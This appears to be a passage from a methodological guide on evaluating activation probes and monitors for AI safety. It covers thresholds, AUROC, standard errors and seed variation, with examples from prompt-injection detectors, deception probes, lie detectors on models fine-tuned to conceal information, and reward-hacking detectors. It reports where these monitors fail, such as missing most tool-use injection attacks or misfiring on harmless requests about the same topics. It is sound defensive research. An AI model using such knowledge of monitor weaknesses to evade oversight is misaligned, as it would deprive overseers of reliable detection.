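An average can also hide the effect of a change in the data. In cross-validation, adding about three typing errors to each message lowered the share of attacks the linear probe caught at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. In the leave-one-dataset-out average, the same errors lowered it by only 3.5 points, from 38.9% to 35.4%. That average includes AgentDojo and BIPIA, where the probe caught less than 3% of attacks even without errors, so its detection rate could hardly fall. On SafeGuard and Jailbreak Classification, where it started at 93.5% and 82.4%, the rate fell by 8.1 and 11.2 points. The smaller average drop therefore doesn't mean the probe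 was less sensitive to typing errors on new datasets.

### Scoring datasets with only one class

AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, because there are no positive-negative pairs to compare. A researcher can instead use a fixed threshold and report the share of attacks caught or the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, depending on which class the dataset contains. Both Fomin and David et al. use a threshold of 0.5, which can be set without data from the held-out dataset.

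The table gives David and colleagues' results on three datasets that involve software tools. InjecAgent contains only attacks, and the other two contain only harmless prompts. The results on attacks and harmless prompts need to be read together, since a probe that flags everything catches every attack but also flags every harmless prompt.

| Probe | InjecAgent attacks caught | xLAM prompts wrongly flagged | APIGen-MT prompts wrongly flagged |
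|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100.0% | 92.7% | 99.6% |
| Mean linear | 90.2% | 77.8% | 99.9% |
| MLP | 35.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Attention | 56.1% | 0.5% | 97.2% |
| MultiMax | 6.6% | 0.1% | 97.1% |

The linear probe's false alarms make its perfect result on InjecAgent much less impressive. It may be flagging the format of tool use rather than the attacks. MultiMax has the highest overall accuracy of the five probes, but it misses nearly all the InjecAgent attacks.

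Combining one-class datasets into a single accuracy figure makes these problems hard to see. The figure also depends on the mix of classes. Harmless prompts make up 67.6% of David and colleagues' collection, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 67.6% accurate, only about ten points below the linear probe. Reporting detection rates and false positive rates separately is clearer.

Another option is to hold out a dataset of attacks and a dataset of harmless prompts together, score both with the same probe and compute an AUROC between them. But if the two datasets differ in topic or format, the probe could separate them perfectly without detecting attacks.

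### What to report

A full report should have a row for every environment, with the number of positives and negatives, the AUROC where it is defined, and the detection and false positive rates at a threshold fixed in advance. Below the rows, it should list the average AUROC, the worst fold and any folds below 0.5.

The rows matter because a change can improve both the average and the worst fold while making results much worse on other folds. *RH-Detect*, for example, fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer whether a transcript shows reward hacking, leaving out one source at a time. The fine-tuned AUROCs are averages over three training runs.

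| Held-out source | Examples | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

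Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC by 0.036 and the worst fold's AUROC from 0.716 to 0.729, but it lowered the AUROC on School of Reward Hacks, the largest source, by 0.140. A reader who saw only the average and the worst score would conclude that fine-tuning had helped on every fold.

Folds with an AUROC below 0.5 need a separate mention because they can cancel out good results in the average. AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two AUROCs of 0.5, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.1 would mostly flag the wrong examples.

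### Why thresholds fail in new environments

A probe can rank examples well in a new environment and still classify them poorly. In the first example above, a threshold of 0.8 works perfectly in environment A but misses every positive in B. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 corrects every error in B but flags every negative in A.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean score is 3 points higher for positives than for negatives. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is then 2.33 points above the mean for negatives. The table shows what happens to this threshold if a new environment raises or lowers every score by 1 point.

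| Change in every score | AUROC | False positive rate | Positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

If a new format adds the same vector m to every activation vector, a linear probe's score w · x + b changes by w · m for positives and negatives alike, so the ranking stays the same.

If the only problem is a misplaced threshold, a developer can fix it without labelled attacks by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the probe's scores on harmless examples from the new environment. But the result then describes the probe plus a recalibration step. David and colleagues kept their threshold at 0.5 when measuring accuracy, to test how a probe performs without any data from its new environment.

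In Fomin's results, the threshold with the highest F1 score ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Part of this range comes from the mix of classes. BIPIA is 95% attacks, so flagging nearly everything gives a high F1 score there. This doesn't explain the low threshold on Deepset, which is only 37% attacks.

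Resetting the threshold does not help when the probe ranks examples poorly. David and colleagues reset it for each held-out dataset to measure detection at a 1% false positive rate. The linear probe still caught only 14.4% of the attacks in Qualifire and 44.8% of those in Jayavibhav. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, its accuracy on the two datasets was similar, at 75.0% and 76.7%.

The team improved the linear probe most by adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after every prompt. They trained the probe on activations from the end of that passage and applied it at the same point for new prompts. This raised accuracy on held-out datasets from 77.5% to 81.5% and the average detection rate at 1% FPR from 38.9% to 47.2%. They suggest that the fixed text makes the activations depend less on the source of the prompt.

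### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested thresholds on pairs of requests that share a topic and have similar phrasing. One request in each pair asks for help with something harmful, and the other with legitimate work. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation can use much of the same vocabulary.

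Schwarz built a probe for each of five language models, two of them community versions with modified refusal behaviour. Schwarz trained the probes on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, taken from the public datasets AdvBench and Alpaca respectively. Each probe scores a request along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful average. Schwarz set each probe's threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 other AdvBench requests, so that the probe would catch about 95% of similar requests.

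He then applied the probes and thresholds, unchanged, to two tests. The source test compares 320 new AdvBench requests with 250 prompts from XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The paired test has 70 harmful requests and their 70 harmless partners.

| Model | AUROC, source test | AUROC, paired test | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Harmless partners allowed, of 70 | XSTest prompts blocked, of 250 |
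|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 13 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 22 | 0 |

On the Llama model, the probe blocked none of the XSTest prompts but blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests in the paired test. A developer who had checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have missed this.

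The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But a harmless request on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another, so moving the threshold could not fully solve the problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still between 22.9% and 32.9%.

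Other probes trained on the same activations failed in the opposite way. Schwarz fitted logistic regressions, support vector machines and small neural networks, and set their thresholds by the same rule. These probes wrongly blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless partners, but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests. The source test did not reveal this problem, because the probes caught at least 92.2% of the harmful requests there.

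The source test was easy partly because its two classes came from different datasets. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of letters had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on it, but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. The activations did contain enough information to separate the pairs, since probes trained on some of the pairs had AUROCs of at least 0.980 on the others for the three models Schwarz tested.

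The exact figures warrant caution, partly because language models wrote the pairs and their mix of topics does not represent real traffic. An automated check found similar phrasing in only 72% of the 450 pairs across all of Schwarz's test sets. A word-based classifier trained on some of the 70 pairs had an AUROC of 0.955 on the others, so the labels can still be largely predicted from wording. Even so, for every model, the AUROC was lower on all four sets of pairs than on the source test.

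### A correction to a published detection rate

Small choices in setting the threshold can change the results considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 95% of deceptive responses at 1% FPR. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated that deception study in *Did you lie?*, they could reproduce the published 96% on role-plays only by copying an apparent error in the released code. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

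The probe scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate should be the 99th percentile of those averages on harmless responses. The code instead pooled all the token scores and took their 99th percentile. Correcting this lowered the detection rate, so the original threshold must have been too low and the false positive rate above 1%.

Pooling tokens gives long responses more weight, which can push the false positive rate per response above its target. Suppose 97 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and three have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. The short responses contribute only 15 of the 19,415 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0.1. A threshold there flags all three short responses, a false positive rate of 3% instead of the intended 1%. The 99th percentile of the response averages is 0.9.

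The correction doesn't affect the study's AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. But it shows that anyone reporting a TPR at 1% FPR should explain exactly how they set the threshold, including which unit counts as one negative.

Cooney and colleagues also tested lie detectors on 13 models they had fine-tuned to conceal something, such as knowing the user's gender. They set the probes' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary Alpaca responses. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52, close to chance.

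This gap could occur without a shift in the threshold. If scores are normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 8.5% of lies at 1% FPR, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54 even when the threshold transfers perfectly. Another probe, which reads the activations as the model answers whether it lied, had the same median AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Comparing the two as monitors would also require their false positive rates on the fine-tuned models.

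### Too few negatives for a 1% false positive rate

When a test set has fewer than 100 negatives, such as the 59 honest role-play responses, a single false alarm puts the false positive rate above 1%. A "TPR at 1% FPR" from such a set is therefore the TPR at zero observed false alarms.

This affects even large datasets if nearly all their examples are positive. AgentDojo has 5,000 prompts in David and colleagues' collection, but 99% of them are attacks, which leaves about 50 harmless ones. The linear probe's detection rate of 0.5% on that dataset therefore depends on a single harmless prompt, and one mislabelled example could explain the low rate.

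One hundred negatives are enough to observe a false positive rate of 1%, but not to measure it precisely. Schwarz's probes blocked none of the 250 XSTest prompts on three of the models, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 1.5%.

For small environments, a researcher can set the threshold on a separate collection of several thousand harmless examples, then report the number of false alarms in the held-out environment, such as "2 of 59". If the threshold must be set on the environment itself, a 5% or 10% false positive rate is more realistic. The separate collection should include harmless examples on the same topics as the attacks, or it could hide the kind of false alarms that Schwarz found.

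## Standard errors, random seeds and small differences

The average AUROC from a leave-one-environment-out evaluation would change somewhat if a research team repeated the evaluation with different test examples, random seeds or environments. A standard error estimates the standard deviation of the average across such repetitions, each with a fresh draw of whatever the researcher treats as random. One average can therefore have several standard errors, and a gain of 0.02 can be large compared with one of them and small compared with another.

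### Three sources of variation

Suppose a researcher tests on K environments and trains S times in each fold, with a different seed each time. The researcher averages the S AUROCs in each environment, then averages the K results. If the sources of variation are independent,

variance of the average = σ²_env / K + σ²_ex / K + σ²_seed / (K × S)

Here σ_env is the standard deviation of the true AUROC across environments, σ_ex is the error from testing a limited number of examples in one environment, and σ_seed is the standard deviation across runs that differ only in seed. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the terms relevant to the claim.

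| Term | What makes it smaller | Claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | More test examples or more environments | These trained probes would score about the same on new examples from the same environments |
| Seeds | More training runs | The training method produced this score, and a lucky run did not |
| Environments | More environments | The method would have about the same average in new environments of a similar kind |

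A claim about new environments needs a standard error that includes variation across environments, examples and seeds. The standard deviation of the K environment scores, divided by √K, includes all three, because each score already contains some error from its examples and seeds. Adding a separate standard error for the examples would count that error twice.

The formula assumes that a seed's effect in one fold is unrelated to its effect in another. If a seed raises or lowers the scores in all folds together, the last term becomes σ²_seed / S, and this term can't be estimated from the spread between environments. To measure seed variation without this assumption, a researcher can average the scores over environments for each seed, then divide the standard deviation of those S averages by √S.

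### Uncertainty from the test examples

AUROC is an average over positive-negative pairs, but pairs that share an example are not independent. One oddly worded honest response can put many pairs in the wrong order. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that accounts for this:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) )

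A is the AUROC, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. Both can come from the data, or from A alone with the shortcuts

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The five-model test of deception probes provides an example. At first, the researcher used a single random split of the role-plays, with about 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues for validation. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. With a typical value of 0.93,

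Q₁ = 0.93 / 1.07 = 0.8692

Q₂ = 2 × 0.8649 / 1.93 = 0.8963

SE = √( (0.0651 + 40 × 0.0043 + 16 × 0.0314) / 697 ) = 0.033

The range from 0.88 to 0.97 is within about 1.5 standard errors of 0.93, so the choice of validation dialogues could explain most of the variation between seeds. Treating the 697 pairs as independent would give a standard error of only 0.010.

The researcher then switched to five-fold cross-validation, which tests all 287 dialogues. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.9365, which is 0.0035 below the minimum of 0.94 that the researcher had set in advance. The standard error for 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues is about 0.014, so the shortfall was about a quarter of a standard error.

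The next table applies the same formula to environments with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

| Examples in each class | SE at AUROC 0.70 | SE at AUROC 0.90 | SE at AUROC 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Held-out scores are usually lower than in-distribution scores, so estimating them with the same precision takes more examples. With 50 examples in each class, the standard error is about three times as large for a score of 0.70 as for a score of 0.97.

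When the classes differ in size, the shortcuts for Q₁ and Q₂ give a standard error that depends on which class is called positive. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) explains that the shortcuts assume exponentially distributed scores, which makes the positives more spread out than the negatives. In the example above, calling the honest dialogues positive and reversing the scores would leave the AUROC at 0.93 but raise the standard error from 0.033 to 0.045.

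DeLong's method avoids this assumption by measuring the spread directly. For each positive, it calculates the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. The variance of the AUROC is then

s²₁ / n₁ + s²₀ / n₀

where s²₁ and s²₀ are the sample variances of those two sets of shares. Take the earlier example of three deceptive responses at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive responses beat 1, 1 and 1/2 of the honest ones, so s²₁ is 1/12. The honest responses lose to 2/3 and 1 of the deceptive ones, so s²₀ is 1/18. The variance is 1/36 + 1/36, which gives a standard error of 0.24 around the AUROC of 0.83. The method can also compare two probes on the same examples, because it estimates how strongly their errors are correlated.

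Both formulas assume that the examples in each class are independent. In safety datasets they often aren't, because a dataset may include several versions of one prompt, several runs of one task or both halves of a pair. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related examples. The researcher draws as many groups as the environment contains, with replacement, recomputes the AUROC from all the examples in those groups, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of these AUROCs is the standard error.

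Ignoring how examples are grouped can make the standard error much too small. Suppose an environment contains 100 prompts in 19 encodings each, and the probe gives every version of a prompt the same score. The 1,900 examples then contain no more information than the 100 prompts, so a formula that treats them as independent gives a standard error too small by a factor of about √19, or 4.4.

### What a seed changes

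A seed fixes the random choices in a run, and which choices are random depends on the detector. For a small neural network, the seed may determine the starting weights, the order of the training examples and which connections are temporarily switched off during training. In some studies, it also determines which examples are used for training and which for testing. Variation between seeds then includes the example error from the previous section, as it did in the five-model test. A report should therefore list what each seed changed.

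Fitting a logistic regression may involve no random choices. Fomin notes that his solver is deterministic and that the dataset names alone determine his held-out folds. Ten seeds would therefore give ten identical AUROCs. Their standard deviation of zero would not show that the result is precise, because slightly different training prompts would still change the probe's weights.

To measure this, a researcher can resample the training data. For each repeat, the researcher draws groups with replacement inside every training environment, fits a new probe and scores it on the same held-out examples. The standard deviation of the scores across repeats is the standard error due to the training sample. Dividing it by the square root of the number of repeats would be a mistake, because more repeats add no new data. In the variance formula, this standard deviation replaces σ_seed, with S equal to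 1.

Some researchers instead train on random subsamples, such as 80% of the data. These subsamples overlap so much that the standard deviation between their results is only about half the standard error for the full training set. To estimate the standard error, one multiplies this standard deviation by √(m / (n − m)), where each subsample contains m of the n groups. For 80%, the multiplier is √(0.8 / 0.2) = 2.

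### Labelling standard deviations and standard errors

The standard deviation across seeds measures how much individual runs vary, while the standard error measures the uncertainty in their average. With S seeds, the standard error is smaller by a factor of √S. If the 0.02 in "0.90 ± 0.02" is a standard deviation over ten seeds, the standard error is about 0.006, so a reader has to know which of the two is reported.

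A study of facial expressions shows how confusing the two can affect conclusions. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect movements of individual facial muscles, and divided the same people into three folds in four random ways. They report that the choice of split alone creates a 95% margin of ±0.034 in AUROC and ±0.065 in F1, and they compare the F1 margin with differences between published methods.

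The margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of a single fold's score. Published scores usually average several folds, so their margin should be smaller. If three folds were independent, their average would have a margin of about ±0.020 in AUROC and ±0.038 in F1. Averaging over the 12 muscle movements in the study would reduce it further, unless their errors are correlated.

Hinduja and colleagues also found that moving from three folds to five raised the single-fold margin for AUROC from 0.034 to 0.051, which they describe as greater instability. Each of the five folds contains fewer people, so its score is noisier, but there are also more scores to average. Dividing each margin by the square root of the number of folds gives similar margins for the average score, 0.020 with three folds and 0.023 with five.

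Hinduja and colleagues recommend leave-one-dataset-out evaluation partly because it has no random split. This removes one source of variation, but the result still depends on which datasets the researcher happens to have, and their own evaluation has only five.

### Numerical differences between runs

Even with the same seed, a language model's activations can change slightly between runs. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when they process a different number of texts at once, which changes how the results are rounded. Rounding is also coarser in lower-precision number formats.

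Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect probes for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained them on activations from one configuration and tested them on activations from others, using batches of 4, 8 or 16 texts and three number formats.

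Averaged over pairs of runs, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0005 at any of the four token positions tested. This is far too small to explain a difference of 0.01 between two probes. Individual decisions changed more often, especially after the model had generated some text.

| Token the probe reads | Decisions that changed, all examples | Same generated tokens in both runs | Different generated tokens |
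|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Nearly all the changes at later tokens occurred because rounding had led the model to generate different words, so the probe scored a different text. Researchers comparing probes on generated responses can avoid this by saving each response once and using the same text and activations for every probe.

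Khatri also retrained all the probes on the same stored activations and got exactly the same accuracies. This confirms that training was deterministic at a fixed seed, but Khatri did not try other seeds and so could not compare the numerical variation with variation between seeds. Both tasks are also fairly easy. Probes for harder safety tasks could have more examples close to the threshold, where a small change in activations can reverse a decision.

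### Seeds and sources in RH-Detect

The fine-tuning experiment in *RH-Detect* used three seeds for each of its six held-out sources, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be compared. The detector is a fine-tuned language model rather than a probe, but the statistics are the same. In each fold, the held-out source did not influence training, thresholds or the choice of model checkpoint.

The average gain from fine-tuning was 0.036. The average AUROC after fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 0.021 between seeds, so its standard error over seeds is

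0.021 / √3 = 0.012

Three values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% interval has to extend further than 1.96 standard errors. For three values, the t distribution has two degrees of freedom and gives a multiplier of 4.30. The margin is therefore 4.30 × 0.012, or about 0.05, and the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.09. Even for these six sources, three seeds are too few to rule out a gain of zero.

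The uncertainty over sources is much larger. The gains on the six sources were +0.030, +0.239, +0.005, +0.056, +0.026 and −0.140. Their standard deviation is 0.121, which gives

0.121 / √6 = 0.050

With five degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.57, so the margin is about 0.13 and the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.16.

| Treated as random | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain | Question |
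|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.012 | −0.02 to 0.09 | Does fine-tuning help on these six sources? |
| Sources | 0.050 | −0.09 to 0.16 | Does fine-tuning help on new sources, on average? |

The average gain depends heavily on two sources. Without the Jozdien set, where the gain was 0.239, the average would be −0.005. Without School of Reward Hacks, where the AUROC fell by 0.140, it would be +0.071.

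Running more seeds would hardly narrow the interval over sources. Based on the standard deviations reported for each source, seed variation accounts for about 2% of the variance between the six gains, so even unlimited seeds would lower the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.049. Doubling the number of sources to 12 would lower it to about 0.035 if the new gains varied as much as the first six.

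Changing the seed may also have shifted the results of several folds in the same direction. If its effects had been independent across folds, the standard deviation of the average would have been about 0.012 instead of 0.021. With only three seeds, this difference could be due to chance.

An interval over sources applies only to new sources that resemble the six in the study, all of which contain open-ended responses. When the team fine-tuned the detector on open-ended data and tested it on multiple-choice questions, the AUROC fell from 0.587 to 0.445. This drop of 0.142 is outside the interval for the average gain, and no statistical formula applied to the six sources could have predicted it.

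Fine-tuning improved the ranking but made the predicted probabilities worse. Averaged over the held-out sources, the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.550 to 1.373. A follow-up with reinforcement learning raised the AUROC on School of Reward Hacks by about 0.018, which the team reports is not statistically significant.

### Fomin's narrow interval

With enough test examples, a confidence interval can be narrow even when results vary widely between environments. Fomin reports a pooled AUROC of 0.912 for prompt-attack probes on Llama-3.1-8B, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 from DeLong's method. The interval is narrow because the calculation uses about 105,000 prompts. The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample and the 17 datasets as fixed.

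The probe's accuracy on the held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The unweighted average was 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points between datasets. The standard error is 16.4 / √17, or about 4.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from 72% to 89%. This interval can't be compared exactly with the AUROC interval because the measures differ, but the AUROC interval is less than half a point wide and clearly doesn't describe the uncertainty about an 18th dataset.

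The uncertainty is larger still for attacks alone. On the six datasets that contain only attacks, the probe caught 73.2% on average, with a standard error of 8.6 points and a 95% interval from about 51% to 95%. A developer who wants to know how many attacks from a new source the probe would catch has six relevant observations, even though the collection contains tens of thousands of attacks.

These calculations treat the datasets as a random sample from a larger population, but researchers use the datasets that are available, and some are closely related. The intervals are therefore rough guides, and related datasets make them too narrow.

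### Comparing probes in pairs

Environments that are difficult for one probe are usually difficult for another. To compare two probes, a researcher should subtract one AUROC from the other within each environment, then calculate the standard error from the K differences. This removes the variation in difficulty that both probes share. In RH-Detect, treating the scores before and after fine-tuning as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.068 over sources, compared with 0.050 for the paired differences.

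The same applies to seeds. If a seed gives both probes an easy test set, both scores will rise, but their difference may stay the same. To compare probes across environments and seeds, the researcher first takes the difference between their scores for each combination of environment and seed, then averages over seeds within each environment. The resulting K averages, one per environment, are the values to use for a claim about new environments. Treating all K × S differences as independent would count six environments with ten seeds each as 60 environments.

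Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, used pairing by seed to measure differences of about 0.01. They asked whether a monitor works better with activations from the conversation in which a model acted than with activations from the model reading a copy of that conversation later. Their monitors are small trainable additions to the monitored model that process the conversation's stored activations and then answer a question about the model's behaviour.

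In the main task, the model judges whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, after the user hints at an answer. The monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The team trained one monitor on activations from the original conversations and others on activations from altered copies. One copy had a paraphrased post, another had an added system prompt explaining that the conversation was a replay, and a third had the original text in a single message.

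They trained every monitor with five seeds. Each seed changed both the training randomness and which examples went into the training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. For each seed, they took the test AUROC of the monitor trained on the original and subtracted that of a monitor trained on a copy.

The largest advantage over the best altered copy was 0.0136, on Qwen3-32B, with a 95% interval of 0.0085 to 0.0186. The multiplier for five differences is 2.776, so the interval implies a standard error of 0.0018 and a standard deviation of 0.0041 across the paired differences.

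Pairing made a clear difference on Gemma-4-31B. The AUROC was 0.97 with the original activations and 0.96 with the single-message copy, and both standard deviations round to 0.01. If both standard deviations were exactly 0.01, an unpaired comparison of the five seeds would give a margin of about 0.015, so the interval would include zero. The paired difference was 0.0094, with an interval of 0.0047 to 0.0140, which excludes zero.

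Oldfield and colleagues found a higher average AUROC with the original activations than with any of the three copies on all four models. They got the same result on two models in a second task, in which an agent reviews code that contains a planted instruction. This consistency is better evidence of a general advantage than any one interval, because each interval reflects only variation across seeds and splits for one model and one dataset. Still, two tasks are too few to estimate how much the advantage would vary in new environments.

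Pairing is also useful when the environments are altered versions of each other. In a project for a technical AI safety programme in January 2026, Ivan Wiryadi translated the test sets for high-stakes probes into Indonesian and scored the same probes on both versions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUROC over ten seeds fell from 0.9046 to 0.8957. The standard deviation of the ten paired differences determines whether this drop of 0.0089 exceeds seed variation. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the 95% margin would be 0.004 and the drop would be clear, but with 0.02 the margin would be 0.014 and the drop could be chance. Either way, a single translation can't show how much AUROC would fall in other languages.

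### Why the folds are not independent

Dividing by √K assumes that the K results are independent, but the folds of a leave-one-environment-out evaluation share most of their training data. Any two folds share four of their five training environments when there are six environments in total, and 15 of 16 when there are 17. An unusual training environment can therefore affect nearly all the scores.

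*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates the standard result that, for random splits, the mean score is an unbiased estimate of performance at the training set size used, even when the splits depend on each other. It is harder to estimate how precise the mean is.

Suppose every fold's score has variance σ² and every two scores have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average = (σ² / K) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

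A positive correlation increases the true variance of the average and makes the scores more alike, so the spread between them underestimates σ. If ρ is 0.1, the true standard error is 1.3 times the usual estimate with six folds and 1.7 times with 17. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) argues that errors in different folds should be positively correlated, because similar training sets tend to produce similar classifiers.

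ρ cannot be determined from the fold scores alone, because scores that are close together could come from a small variance or from a large variance with a high correlation. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) describes the general result, proved by Bengio and Grandvalet, that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every data distribution.

Overlap between training sets doesn't necessarily make the average less precise. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that the main part of the variance of K-fold cross-validation does not depend on K. Under reasonable conditions, leaving out one example at a time gives the smallest variance of any K-fold design, although its training sets overlap the most. The theory assumes independent examples from one population, so it would apply to whole environments only if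 they were also like random draws from one population.

For repeated random splits, Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that allows for the shared data. Instead of dividing the variance of the S differences by S, the researcher multiplies it by

1/S + n_test / n_train

This correction applies to the study by Oldfield and colleagues because its five splits reuse the same examples. With 80% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the multiplier rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325, and every interval widens by about 27%. The table includes this correction for the comparison with the single-message copy.

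| Model | Advantage of original activations | Published 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0106 | 0.0044 to 0.0167 | 0.003 to 0.018 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0136 | 0.0085 to 0.0186 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.0044 | −0.0015 to 0.0103 | −0.003 to 0.012 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0094 | 0.0047 to 0.0140 | 0.003 to 0.015 |

The correction does not change which intervals include zero, so the advantage on the other three models survives it.

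No equally well-founded correction exists for folds made of whole environments. A rough check is to apply the same rule with a ratio of one test environment to K − 1 training environments. For the six sources in RH-Detect, this would widen the margin from 0.13 to about 0.19. Publishing the difference in every environment is more useful, because readers can then see whether one or two environments determine the average.

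### How many environments a small difference needs

A researcher can estimate before a study how many environments it needs. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. To reach it, the true difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The required number of environments is therefore

K = (2.80 × σ_d / δ)²

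where δ is the true average difference between two probes and σ_d is the standard deviation of their paired differences across environments. To detect a difference of 0.02 when σ_d is 0.05,

K = (2.80 × 0.05 / 0.02)² = 49

| True average difference | Environments needed if σ_d = 0.05 | Environments needed if σ_d = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 196 | 1,130 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 283 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 71 |

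The second column uses a standard deviation close to the one in RH-Detect. The formula slightly underestimates small values of K because it ignores the wider t distribution. Correlation between folds would raise all the numbers.

Existing collections are much smaller than this. Even David and colleagues, with 29 datasets, have only seven that contain both classes. By the formula, a study with seven environments can detect an average AUROC difference of 0.02 only if σ_d is below about 0.02, which means the two probes must differ by nearly the same amount in every environment.

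Larger test sets and more seeds can reduce the part of σ_d that comes from limited test examples and variation between training runs, but not the part that comes from real differences in how the two probes respond to each environment. If those differences are large, the average may be the wrong thing to optimise, since a developer may care more about the environments where the new probe is worse.

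Researchers with few environments can still make a narrower claim. A paired test on thousands of examples may show convincingly that one probe is 0.02 better in a particular environment, but it doesn't show whether that probe would be better in others.

### A reporting template

This template keeps the different kinds of uncertainty separate.

```
ENVIRONMENTS
  Number (K), how we chose them, and which ones we merged:
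  For each: positives, negatives, AUROC, standard error over examples
  Method for that standard error, and the groups we resampled:

TRAINING RUNS
  Number of seeds (S) or resampled training sets:
  What changed between runs (weights, data order, sample, split):
  Standard deviation of the average AUROC between runs:
  Standard error due to training runs:

AVERAGE
  Mean AUROC over environments:
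  Standard deviation between environments:
  Standard error over environments:

COMPARISON
  Paired difference in each environment:
  Mean difference and standard deviation of the differences:
  Standard error and 95% interval, with the t multiplier:

CLAIM
  New examples, new training runs or new environments:
```

The fine-tuning comparison in RH-Detect could read: "Over six held-out sources, fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.036 on average (standard deviation between sources 0.121, standard error 0.050, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.16, critical t = 2.57). The changes ranged from −0.140 to +0.239. With the sources fixed, the standard error over three seeds was 0.012."

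## How many training environments, and how different

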